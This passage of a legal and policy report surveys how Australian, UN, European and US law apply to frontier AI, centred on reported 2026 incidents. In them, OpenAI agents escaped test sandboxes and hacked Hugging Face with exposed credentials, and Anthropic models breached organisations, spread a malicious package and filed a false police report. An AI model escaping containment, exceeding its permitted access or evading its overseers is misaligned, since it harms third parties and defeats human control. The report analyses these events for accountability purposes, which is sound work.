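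Australia had no frontier AI statute. Its government had proposed mandatory guardrails for high-risk AI in 2024, but set them aside in its December 2025 national plan, which relied on existing laws and a new AI safety institute. As in Britain, existing duties to report a breach fall mainly on the organisation that holds the data. They do not clearly cover a developer in another country that discovers its agent has been reading someone else's files.

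Australia's Criminal Code makes hacking a crime, and the offence can cover an intrusion from abroad into a computer in Australia. The basic offence carries up to two years in prison. To prove it, prosecutors must show that a person caused access to restricted data, intended to do so and knew that the access was unauthorised. As under the American statute, intent would be hard to prove if nobody was watching the agent.

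Australian law offers another way to prove a company's state of mind. A court can find that a company authorised an offence if its corporate culture encouraged or tolerated the conduct, so prosecutors need not find a director who ordered it. If a developer knew that its AI agents kept breaking out of tests and carried on without fixing the problem, a prosecutor could argue that it tolerated the break-ins. But the rule also requires that an employee, agent or officer of the company committed the physical part of the offence. Courts would probably not treat software as any of these, so they would have to decide whether the people who launched it had done enough to count as committing that part themselves.

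Australia's Privacy Act might also apply, since it covers foreign companies that do business in the country, and the penalty for a serious breach can exceed A$50 million. But the regulator would first need to show that the files contained personal information and that OpenAI had collected or handled it, not just that its agent had gained access to the system. None of these legal options sets a simple rule that a developer must keep its agents out of other people's computers.

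### What the United Nations can require

Many politicians want the UN to deal with incidents like this one. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* reports that the British MP Darren Jones wrote an open letter urging the UN to intervene in "the unsafe development of super intelligence". The UN's ability to intervene depends largely on which of its bodies acts.

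The Security Council has the most power, because it can adopt resolutions that bind every member state. In 2004 it ordered all of them to pass laws keeping nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists and other private groups. In principle it could also require governments to license large AI training runs or punish developers whose agents attack other countries. But the United States and China can each veto a resolution. The day before the Council met on AI in September 2026, Trump told the General Assembly that his country rejected any "globalist scheme to control AI".

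At that meeting, on 23 September, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told Security Council members that AI could resemble a new renaissance or "a new industrial revolution of upheaval and disarray". In a separate briefing, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, warned the Council that AI could be "a risk to humanity as a whole" if people managed it badly.

The UN General Assembly, where all 193 member states have a vote, can only make recommendations. In August 2025 it created two bodies for AI, both limited to non-military uses. The first is an independent scientific panel of 40 experts, who serve in a personal capacity and write a yearly report on AI's opportunities, risks and effects. Like the reports of the UN's climate panel, it must be relevant to policy without prescribing any. The Assembly appointed the experts in February 2026, with the United States voting against. The second is the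 Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting of governments, companies and others. Its first session is planned for Geneva in July 2026 and its second for New York in 2027.

Neither body can inspect a laboratory or fine anyone. The panel could still help governments resolve their disagreement about how dangerous the most capable systems are, which has held back legislation. A shared account of the evidence, from experts whom no single government or company had chosen, would make it harder for a leader to dismiss or exaggerate the risks. However, its yearly reports may not keep up with developments in AI. AISI's directors wrote that the prospect of AI improving itself without people had come much closer "in recent months".

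In a separate campaign for firmer limits, more than 200 prominent people, including Nobel laureates and AI researchers, published the Global Call for AI Red Lines during the Assembly's annual meeting in September 2025. They urged governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things that AI must never do or be used for, with strong means of enforcement. The organisers' examples, which they did not present as a fixed list, include AI control of nuclear weapons, impersonation of humans, and systems that copy themselves without permission.

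Such lines would be easier to apply than a ban on superintelligence, because an inspector can tell whether a system has copied itself to another computer without deciding how intelligent it is. Detecting a breach in a secret laboratory would be much harder, and governments would have to let inspectors in. A month before the campaign's deadline, Burnham was still asking countries to support the principle of human control and was aiming for an agreement almost a year after that deadline.

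### The Council of Europe's treaty

One treaty on AI exists, the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which the Council of Europe opened for signature in September 2024. The Council is a human rights organisation of 46 countries and is separate from the European Union. Countries outside Europe can join the convention, and the United States signed it under President Biden. It takes effect once five signatories, including at least three Council members, have ratified it, and it binds only those that ratify. The United Kingdom had signed but not ratified it by September 2026, when the human rights committee asked the government for a timetable.

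States that ratify the treaty must ensure that AI systems respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law throughout their lifecycle. They must assess and reduce risks, give people a way to challenge serious harm, set up effective oversight and, where the context calls for it, make sure people know they are dealing with a machine. They must also consider whether to ban or suspend uses that are incompatible with human rights, though each state makes that decision itself.

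These duties apply fully to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For other companies, a state can either apply the convention's duties directly or take "other appropriate measures", which could be much weaker than a statute. States report on their progress to a conference of the parties, but the convention has no court of its own and sets no fines, so any penalty for a company would have to come from national law.

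The convention's exemptions are wide. A state does not have to apply it to activities that protect its national security interests, although those activities must still respect international law and the state's own democratic institutions. The convention does not cover national defence. A government could therefore build a highly capable hacking agent for its intelligence service without carrying out the risk assessments that the treaty requires for a system that awards welfare payments.

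The convention also exempts research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. This exemption would cover most frontier training. A state that had ratified the convention could hardly rely on it for a test like the one that ended with agents in the Medicare files, at least once developers knew that their agents could get out.

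## Which US federal laws already apply to what a frontier system does?

General laws on hacking, weapons, negligence and defective products apply to the people and companies that build and use frontier models, although no US federal statute regulates these models specifically. As the privacy group EPIC writes in *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*, "No law has an AI exemption." These laws work well against a person who uses an AI agent to commit a crime, but much less well when an agent does something nobody asked for, because most serious crimes require a person who intended the act or at least knew about it.

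### Early access, if the developer agrees

The closest thing to a federal check on frontier models is Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026. The order gave agencies until 1 August to create a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency uses the results to decide which models count as "covered frontier models".

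The same agencies had to design a voluntary framework under which a developer can ask whether a model it is still building will count as covered. The developer can then give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government can choose these partners together, so that a power company, for example, can use the model to find weaknesses in its own network before criminals do. The public may not get the model until some time after this limited release.

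A developer that ignores the framework faces no penalty. Under section 3(c), nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new AI models. Congress could still create a licence, and agencies keep their powers under other laws. But if government testers found that a model could shut down a hospital's network, they could not use the framework to delay the model's release. They would have to persuade the developer or find another legal power.

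Little is public about what developers have done under the order. The benchmarking is classified and the framework allows nondisclosure agreements, so outsiders can't easily tell how many models the government has examined or what happened when one scored high enough to cause concern.

Section 4 directs the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting anyone who "utilizes AI to illegally access or damage a computer". It lists existing statutes on identity fraud, computer intrusion and wire fraud, and creates no new crime. The wording applies more clearly to a thief who directs an agent to attack a bank than to a developer whose agent does so without instructions.

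### Whose intention counts in a hacking case?

The main federal hacking law is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, 18 U.S.C. 1030, which covers practically any computer connected to the internet. Its basic offence is obtaining information by intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation or going beyond the access one has. Separate offences cover damage, each with its own requirement about the defendant's state of mind. The table compares these offences with the main federal crimes on biological and chemical weapons.

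| Provision of 18 U.S.C. | Conduct | State of mind | Maximum prison term, first offence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1030(a)(2) | Accessing a computer without authorisation and obtaining information | Intent to make the unauthorised access | 1 year, or 5 in aggravated cases such as hacking for profit |
| 1030(a)(5)(A) | Sending a program or command that damages a computer | Knowledge of sending it, intent to damage | Usually 10 years in serious cases |
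| 1030(a)(5)(B) | Damaging a computer after unauthorised access | Intent for the access, recklessness about the damage | Usually 5 years in serious cases |
| 175(a) | Developing, acquiring or possessing a biological agent for use as a weapon | Knowledge | Life |
| 229 | Making, possessing or using a chemical weapon, or helping someone do so | Knowledge | Life, or the death penalty if someone dies |

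The basic hacking offence doesn't depend on motive, so someone who breaks into a server out of curiosity is as guilty as someone who wants to sell its contents, although the sentence may differ. But the access must be intentional. Congress changed the requirement from "knowingly" to "intentionally" in 1986, and the Senate committee's report explained that the conduct or result must have been the person's "conscious objective". A developer that merely suspected its agents might break into somebody's server would probably not meet that test. Prosecutors can sometimes prove knowledge by showing that a defendant deliberately avoided learning the truth, but that doesn't by itself show that the defendant wanted the break-in to happen.

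The case is straightforward when a person orders an agent to hack a particular company, because the agent is then a tool like any other hacking program. An instruction such as "get me their price list, I don't care how" is harder, though a jury could reasonably infer that the person wanted the agent to break in if necessary. When the user asks only for something lawful, as the retailer did in the earlier price-list case, there may be no one with the required intent.

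Prosecuting the company does not avoid the problem of proving intent. A company can be guilty of a crime that an employee commits at work for the company's benefit, but software is not an employee. Mondaq's *Agentic AI and the Looming Problem of Criminal Scienter* quotes the rule that corporate criminal liability "depends on the wrongful intent of specific employees". Some courts have treated the combined knowledge of several employees as the company's, but they have been much less willing to combine employees' states of mind to establish intent.

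Peterson and Nolette cite a warning from the law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin that if liability depends on intention, companies might escape it by using AI. Ayres and Balkin would rather judge conduct by objective standards such as reasonable care. Such standards would solve the problem in civil cases but are less attractive in criminal ones, where most people think a prison sentence should require more than a mistake.

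Victims can also sue under the Act if they have lost at least $5,000 in a year or suffered certain other harms. They have to prove a violation, including intent. The Act bars civil claims for "the negligent design or manufacture of computer hardware, computer software, or firmware". A developer whose poorly trained agent broke into a server would have a good argument that the victim's complaint was really about negligent design.

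### Weapons that nobody meant to make

The biological weapons statute covers people who knowingly develop, acquire or possess a biological agent for use as a weapon. It exempts peaceful purposes such as medical research, but possessing an agent of a type or quantity that no peaceful purpose justifies is a separate crime, punishable by up to ten years in prison. The chemical weapons statute covers assistance more broadly, prohibiting helping anyone "in any way" to break its main rule. Under 18 U.S.C. 842(p), it is a crime to teach someone to make a weapon of mass destruction if the teacher intends the teaching to be used for a federal crime of violence, or knows that the learner intends to use it for one.

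If an extremist followed a chatbot's instructions for making a nerve agent, the extremist would clearly be guilty. The developer probably would not be, because knowing that some customers might misuse a product is different from knowing what this customer planned. The developer's legal position would be worse if an employee had read the conversation, understood the plan and left the account open.

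Suppose a vaccine researcher asked an autonomous agent to make a harmless virus grow faster, and the agent ordered DNA for a dangerous one from a commercial supplier. The researcher had a peaceful purpose and didn't know about the order, so no one would have knowingly acquired a weapon. A person who later found the delivery and kept it without a peaceful reason could commit an offence. These statutes would give police a strong case against someone who wanted a weapon, but they do not require a developer to find out whether its model can design one.

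### Carelessness and defective products

Civil claims for negligence and defective products don't require criminal intent, so they are a better fit for autonomous acts. Both are mostly matters of state law, although federal courts often hear them. A negligence claimant has to show that the developer could have foreseen the general kind of harm, but does not have to show that it could have foreseen exactly how the agent would get out. Each published break-in makes foreseeability easier to prove against later developers.

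Product liability concerns the product more than its maker's behaviour. A claimant has to show that a product's manufacture, design or warnings were defective and that the defect caused an injury. In many states, a claimant alleging a design defect must also prove that a safer design was practical. Courts have not settled whether AI software is a "product". In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a mother whose son had killed himself proceed with product liability claims over the design of Character.AI's chatbot app. Scientific American's *Why I’m Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT* describes a federal suit alleging that OpenAI's systems are defectively designed products.

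A claimant may struggle to show what is defective about an agent that behaves well ten thousand times and then breaks into a server. They may not be able to point to a faulty line of code, because the behaviour came from training. A missing external control is easier to explain to a jury. If the developer could have blocked the agent's internet access at little cost, failing to do so looks like a defect in the whole system, even if no one can explain why the model acted as it did.

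Damages also become less useful as the possible harm grows, because a company can't pay more than it has. In November 2026, the nonprofits Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and The Alliance for Secure AI pointed out in their *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) that Anthropic had told investors a catastrophic AI incident might be too large for the entire insurance industry to cover. The threat of a lawsuit gives a developer a reason to prevent a $10 million break-in, but much less reason to spend more on preventing a disaster that would bankrupt it anyway.

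### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where people share AI models and data. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked it during a test of their ability to find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI had switched off some of its products' usual safeguards to measure the models' full capabilities. In its technical report, OpenAI attributes the attack to agents running on two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a research prototype that it never intended to release.

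The agents were supposed to stay in isolated environments. They got out through Artifactory, a program that supplied them with software packages, and reached the public internet on 8 July. They found login credentials that Hugging Face's users had exposed online and used them together with flaws in Hugging Face's own systems. By 13 July they had run code on 41 of its production dataset servers and downloaded four private code repositories. *Advocates sue OpenAI over Hugging Face hack under California anti-hacking law* (California Political Review, 2026) reports that an independent review found several hundred agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July and told Hugging Face the next day.

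There had been several warnings:

- Around 26 May, an OpenAI team saw an agent using an improvised message board in Artifactory, and saw agents reaching the internet when they were not supposed to.
- On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced the activity to a hacking test, but the people on call advised that they did not have to stop it.
- On 5 July, after another alert, staff found that Artifactory had been compromised at administrator level. OpenAI took it offline, cancelled the agents' credentials and blocked the flaws it had found.
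- On 7 July, OpenAI restarted the tests. The agents got out the next day through a different flaw.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed some warning signs and failed to act on others. OpenAI accepts that, in hindsight, some of them could have led to an earlier response. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the outside reviewers, METR and Redwood Research, looked only at events from 7 to 13 July. The public account of the earlier warnings therefore comes mainly from OpenAI, which would have to defend itself in any court case.

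#### Could prosecutors charge anyone?

Most elements of the basic federal hacking offence are easy to find here. Hugging Face had not authorised the access, and a user who carelessly leaves a password in a public file does not authorise others to enter the company's servers. The agents obtained information from servers connected to the internet. It wouldn't matter that the agents had no wish to cause harm. Fortune (2026) reports that Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

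It is hard to identify a person who intended the break-in. The staff who started the test wanted the agents to solve hacking exercises inside an isolated environment. The staff who let the June run continue knew that agents were misbehaving on OpenAI's own network, but no public evidence shows that they wanted an attack on anyone else. OpenAI says nobody there knew about the attack on Hugging Face while it was happening. Letting the run continue might have been reckless, but recklessness isn't enough for the basic offence, and the separate offence of recklessly causing damage still requires intentional access.

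A prosecutor could argue more broadly that a company which removes an agent's safeguards and tells it to hack intends whatever hacking follows. A court is unlikely to accept this on the known facts, because the offence requires a lack of permission and OpenAI had permission to attack its own test systems. But Just Security notes that it is still uncertain how prosecutors and courts will respond to harm from generative AI. Internal messages could also strengthen the case, for example if they showed that someone had watched the agents enter Hugging Face and let them continue. Federal prosecutors usually have five years to bring charges. A company convicted of a felony would typically face a fine of up to $500,000, or twice the gain or loss if that were greater, which is very little for OpenAI.

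#### What could Hugging Face claim?

A civil claim under the federal hacking law would face the same problem of intent. Strict product liability would not fit Hugging Face's case either. OpenAI had not sold the research prototype to anyone. GPT-5.6 Sol was a product, but the agents that attacked were running in an internal test without the product's safeguards.

Negligence is the more promising claim. Hugging Face could argue that a careful developer would have stopped the tests in June, or kept them off any network with a route to the internet until it understood how the agents had got out. OpenAI would reply that it had repaired the known flaws and could not have known about the new one. But Hugging Face need not show that OpenAI could have predicted the new flaw, because a second escape is a foreseeable result of failing to contain the first. OpenAI could also point out that users had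 exposed their own credentials and that other companies' software had flaws, which might reduce its share of the blame. Hugging Face would still have to overcome the courts' reluctance to award negligence damages for purely financial losses.

A judge may never consider any of this. Hugging Face indicated that it would not take legal action, and Nvidia agreed to buy it in September. Nvidia sells chips to AI developers, so it has a commercial reason not to sue one of the largest.

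#### The first lawsuit

The nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 29 September. Its founder, Tyler Whitmer, told Politico that after Hugging Face declined to act, it was important that somebody did. The suit relies on California's hacking law, which covers anyone who "knowingly" and without permission accesses a computer or causes someone or something else to access it. The California wording favours claimants more than the federal wording does, because knowledge is easier to prove than purpose and the California law expressly covers causing access.

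LASST also relies on the California rule that a defendant can't escape liability by saying its AI acted autonomously. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) quotes that rule as covering AI "alleged to have caused a harm to the plaintiff". The rule removes a defence but does not prove that OpenAI knew about the access. The wording is also a problem for LASST, the plaintiff, because the agents harmed Hugging Face, and LASST says that, as far as it knows, no AI has hacked it.

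LASST is trying to get round the second difficulty by suing under California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets private parties challenge unlawful business practices if they have lost money or property. The group argues that it spent staff time and resources dealing with the incident, according to Business Today's *OpenAI faces lawsuit over Hugging Face system breach incident*. California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023, as long as the spending was not merely for the lawsuit itself. LASST wants an order to stop OpenAI's technology from accessing other people's systems without permission. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit". There was no public sign of a ruling by early December.

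If LASST won, the order could make OpenAI answerable to a court whenever its agents broke into a computer, which no federal law does. The order would apply only to OpenAI, but Whitmer has said that the same legal theory would cover incidents at other companies.

### Anthropic's three breaches

After OpenAI's disclosure, other developers also reported incidents. On 30 July, Anthropic revealed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). One model, Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software, and the package ran on 15 systems.

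The federal hacking law applies to these breaches in the same way. The offence of sending damaging code requires an intention to cause damage, and there is no public evidence that Anthropic's staff wanted the models to attack real organisations. Negligence may be easier to argue than in OpenAI's case, because a misconfigured test suggests that a person set something up wrongly, whereas OpenAI can say that its agents defeated security controls through a flaw nobody knew about. The malicious package also reached computers outside the test, which could mean more possible claimants.

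Later incidents raised questions about other laws. The four nonprofits' complaint mentions a false report that an Anthropic model submitted to the Philadelphia police. Under 18 U.S.C. 1001, it is a crime to "knowingly and willfully" make a materially false statement to a federal agency. That offence may not cover the visa applications that another Anthropic model filed with the State Department, because Anthropic had asked the model to fill in a practice form.

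### Investigations and other lawsuits

An FTC official confirmed an industry-wide probe of AI developers on 30 September, according to Reuters' *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). Axios' *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (2026) reports that the probe began before OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, so the attack cannot have prompted it. The FTC can demand documents and ask a court to enforce the demand. It can then bring a case, negotiate a settlement or drop the matter. By early December it had not announced any result.

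Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into the Hugging Face breach in September, according to Axios' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (2026). A Senate committee can call witnesses and demand documents, but it can't punish a company for an agent's break-in. The inquiry could still matter in court if it produced evidence of what OpenAI's staff knew in June.

The Justice Department's Super Intelligence Task Force could in theory coordinate a criminal case. When the task force asks, prosecutors should notify it before they open an AI investigation and again before they bring charges or settle. They can skip this step in emergencies, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse*. Bracewell expects the process to slow some investigations and give defence lawyers another office to lobby. Stephen Weiss, one of the task force's leaders, says it will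 press companies to maintain safeguards over how their systems behave. The task force is also preparing guidance on how to judge companies' compliance measures, which federal prosecutors already consider when deciding whether to charge a company. The guidance could therefore influence developers without any new law.

The task force is also responsible for challenging state AI laws, because it absorbed the group created for that purpose in January by the Department of Justice's *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026) memorandum. The department's lawyers may therefore end up prosecuting the misuse of AI while trying to strike down state rules meant to prevent it.

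Bracewell cites two recent federal cases involving AI. In one, prosecutors in New York accused people of diverting servers with advanced American technology to China. In the other, they alleged that someone had used generative AI to commit a large fraud. Both cases fit easily within existing criminal law because the people charged are accused of breaking it on purpose. By early December there was no public sign of a federal charge against a frontier developer over something its agents did without instructions.

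States have been more aggressive. Florida sued OpenAI in June for allegedly misrepresenting ChatGPT's safety, and the Florida Department of Legal Affairs complaint relies on the state's law against deceptive and unfair trade practices. In September Florida asked the judge to stop OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, and that request was still pending in mid-November. Eight other states sued OpenAI in October, claiming that ChatGPT had coached users to harm themselves or others. They want financial penalties and an order barring OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure they are aligned with human values, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*.

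The four nonprofits filed the most ambitious suit on 12 November against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business, asking a California judge to freeze development of the most advanced models. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), they argue that recursive self-improvement and the development of AGI or superintelligence are in themselves unlawful business practices. The complaint lists many incidents, including the Australian Medicare breach, and relies heavily on the executives' own warnings. CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech* mentions one such warning, Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that AI development turns out disastrously.

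The nonprofits have a difficult case because no statute prohibits building superintelligence. They argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance, an old legal category for activities that endanger the health or comfort of a whole community. Under this doctrine, courts can order a factory to stop poisoning a river, and they sometimes act before the harm happens. But a judge would have to decide how likely a catastrophe was, which experts dispute, and then supervise some of the largest companies in the world. Many judges would consider that a job for legislators. A narrower order, such as one requiring better containment of agents during tests, would be easier to justify because it could be based on incidents that have already happened.

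### Building agents that refuse

O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues propose "law-following AI" that would refuse to break the law even when a crime would help the person it works for. They give priority to high-stakes uses such as government, and to basic criminal and constitutional law over minor rules such as parking regulations.

The argument draws on the law governing human agents, such as employees. An employee who commits a burglary on the boss's orders is still guilty of it. *The Law-Following AI Framework* quotes the proposal's explanation that this rule stops employers from benefiting by passing the harm from their projects on to others. An employer who wants a crime committed must find someone willing to risk prison. An obedient AI agent does not fear prison, so using one removes a check that the law has always assumed. O'Keefe and his co-authors would replace that check with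 design requirements and with legal duties that apply to the agent itself.

In the Hugging Face attack, a rule against using other people's credentials without permission would have applied on 10 July, when an agent found 14 credentials in a public dataset and shared them with other agents. An agent might not have followed the rule. OpenAI had deliberately relaxed its safeguards for the test, and says its product safeguards would have detected the activity as unsafe. A developer could let an agent attack practice systems while still barring it from strangers' computers. But an agent that holds back may reveal less about what a criminal could do with a stolen copy of the model, which is partly what such tests are for.

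Legislators wrote most laws with humans in mind, and *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) warns that an action that is harmless when a person does it can be harmful when AI systems do it at superhuman speed or scale. For example, large numbers of trading agents might learn to get around rules designed to stop people from manipulating markets. An agent could therefore obey every existing law and still cause serious damage. Legislators have good reason to write additional laws, but agents should still obey the existing ones.

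If accessing a server is a crime only when it is intentional, it is also unclear how the law applies to software that may have no intentions in the legal sense. O'Keefe and his co-authors largely avoid this problem by asking whether an act would be illegal if a human did it. That test works for using a stranger's password, but it works less well for fraud, because the same false statement can be a lie or an honest mistake depending on what the speaker believed. A designer would need some test for what an agent "believed".

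A cautious agent could also refuse lawful work. For example, a security firm might have a client's written permission to break into the client's network, and an agent that treated all hacking as illegal would refuse to help. But an agent that accepted any claim of permission would be easy to trick. Lawyers often disagree about whether something is legal, so a practical standard would probably have to focus on clear and serious offences and let the agent ask a person about the rest.

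Kolt observes that customers have adopted autonomous agents, despite a prediction that society would reject them unless designers had a credible way to make them safe. If the market won't demand law-following agents, legislators may have to require them, but no federal law currently does. Executive Order 14409 has no such requirement, and the Accord's clause on hacking is voluntary. Members of Congress have proposed bills on liability for AI agents, but none had become law by early December.

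Negligence law could still push developers to train agents to leave strangers' computers alone. If several companies showed that they could do this, a court might decide that a reasonable developer would do the same. But the court could rule only after an agent had caused harm and the victim had sued, and Hugging Face did not sue.

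## What do US state laws require of frontier developers?

Three states have passed laws that impose duties on frontier developers whether or not a victim sues. California's has been in force since 1 January 2026, and New York's and Illinois's take effect on 1 January 2027. They require the largest developers to publish and follow a policy for managing catastrophic risk, and to report serious incidents to the state. None forbids developers from building or releasing a dangerous model. Even so, the Trump administration has spent a year trying to displace state AI laws without an act of Congress.

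### California's SB 53

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's first frontier AI bill, SB 1047, in 2024, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025) notes. He signed a successor, SB 53, on 29 September 2025. The first disclosure duties under SB 53 start on 1 January 2026, according to CEB's *2026 Key Statutory Developments*.

California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 calculations, the same threshold South Korea uses. The count includes later fine-tuning as well as the original training run. Developers come under SB 53 as soon as they start training a model they intend to take past that threshold.

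Most of the duties fall on "large frontier developers", those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, including affiliates. Smaller frontier developers must publish a short report with each new model, covering details such as its intended uses and supported languages. They must also report serious incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But the penalties section covers only large developers, so a smaller one that hid an incident would break the law without risking a fine under it.

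A large developer must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that covers ten subjects, including how it decides whether a model is dangerous, what safeguards it applies, how it uses outside assessors and how it protects unreleased model weights from theft. The developer must review the framework every year. With each new model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results and the extent to which outsiders were involved in them. It can redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger security if published, as long as it explains why and keeps the full version for five years.

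The framework must cover risks from models that the developer uses only internally, including the risk that a model evades the systems meant to oversee it. Large developers send California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of their assessments of these risks every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they choose. California's law goes further here than China's rules on generative AI, which exempt models that stay inside the company. State officials might learn about recursive self-improvement while it was happening, if the developer's assessment addressed it.

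#### What counts as a catastrophe?

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must do at least one of these things:

1. Give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
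2. Without meaningful human supervision, carry out a cyberattack or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.
3. Evade the control of its developer or user.

The second and third items describe what a machine might do by itself, which is unusual for a statute. This wording avoids the problem of intent that makes federal hacking cases so difficult, because nobody has to show that a person wanted the attack. A developer also can't leave escape out of its assessments by arguing that no customer would ask for it. The definition determines which dangers developers have to assess, manage and disclose, but it does not make it unlawful for a model to escape.

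The definition excludes harm from lawful federal government activity and from information that is already public in much the same form. SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency.

#### Which incidents must a developer report?

A developer has 15 days from discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to the Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The law recognises four kinds of incident:

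- unauthorised access to model weights, or theft of them, that results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has become real
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model's use of deception to undermine its developer's controls or monitoring, if this shows a materially greater catastrophic risk and did not happen in a test designed to provoke it

OpenAI may not have had to report the attack on Hugging Face under this list. Its agents injured nobody, and nothing public suggests damage anywhere near $1 billion. The only other ground for reporting it would be deception. The agents got past OpenAI's controls in a test meant to provoke hacking rather than deception, but OpenAI could argue that exploiting a software flaw does not deceive anyone. Anthropic could say much the same about its three breaches. State officials will therefore hear little about near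 misses, though they could learn more from those than from a disaster that has already happened.

Employees may fill some of this gap. Under SB 53, a frontier developer may not silence or punish staff who work on these risks when they warn the attorney general, a federal authority or their managers about a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law. Staff are protected if they have reasonable cause for their belief, even if they turn out to be wrong. If a dismissed employee sues and shows that the warning contributed to the dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it. SB 53 does not protect warnings to journalists, and staff who don't work on these risks have to rely on California's general whistleblower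 law.

#### Penalties and enforcement

The maximum penalty under SB 53 is $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue for any company large enough to be subject to it. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty, and the law does not provide for inspections. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) predicts that enforcement will depend on "media reports, whistleblower tips, and suspicions of the California Attorney General".

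Outsiders cannot easily tell how much developers have reported in the law's first year, because incident reports are exempt from California's public records law. From 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must give the governor and legislature a yearly report with anonymised totals, and the attorney general must do the same for whistleblower reports. New York and Illinois cannot enforce their laws before that date.

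### Can a developer release a model it considers dangerous?

SB 53 does not directly forbid a developer from releasing a dangerous model. If a developer's tests show that its new model can break into hospital networks unaided and might get around its operators' controls, the developer can still release it after assessing the danger, reviewing its safeguards as part of the decision to release, and publishing a summary of what it found.

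The main legal obstacle would be the developer's own framework. If the company had committed in its framework never to release a model with those abilities, releasing one would break the law, because SB 53 penalises large developers that fail to follow their frameworks. This is an advance on voluntary commitments such as those of 2023.

But the company sets the threshold itself, and could have chosen a very high one or described it too vaguely for anyone to prove a breach. It could also change the framework before the release and publish the new version, with its reasons, up to 30 days later. The law therefore discourages firm promises, because a developer that makes one runs more legal risk than a developer that promises nothing specific.

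Disclosure can still discourage a release. A developer that admitted in its published summary that a model can attack hospitals would alarm customers and insurers, and the victims of a later attack could use the admission as evidence of carelessness. Lying in the summary to avoid this would break the law's ban on materially false statements.

### The ban that New York dropped

New York's legislators passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that this original version prohibited developers from deploying frontier models that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". An earlier draft from the New York State Senate defined critical harm as death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage, caused by weapons of mass destruction or by criminal conduct by a model acting with limited human intervention.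 The attorney general could have asked a court for an order as well as a penalty.

The draft also defined reportable incidents more broadly. They included a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user", if this was evidence of a greater risk of critical harm. This definition fits the attack on Hugging Face much better than anything in SB 53.

The ban on risky deployment would have been difficult to apply, since a judge would have had to decide how much risk was unreasonable. It would also have covered only a model's deployment, not its training. Industry groups had wider objections to the Act. IAPP's *NY sends AI frontier model bill to the governor's desk* reports that the AI Alliance Association thought developers could not foresee every harm. The group expected the Act to create a compliance bureaucracy that would distract developers from their existing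 safety work, and thought developers would probably withhold advanced models from New York.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act only after legislators had agreed to change it, according to her memo quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). She signed the original on 19 December 2025 and the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

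The amendment, which appears in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repeals the original article and replaces it with one modelled on SB 53. The law no longer bans developers from deploying a model that poses an unreasonable risk. The amendment also cuts the maximum penalties to a tenth of their original size. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that they are now $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a later one.

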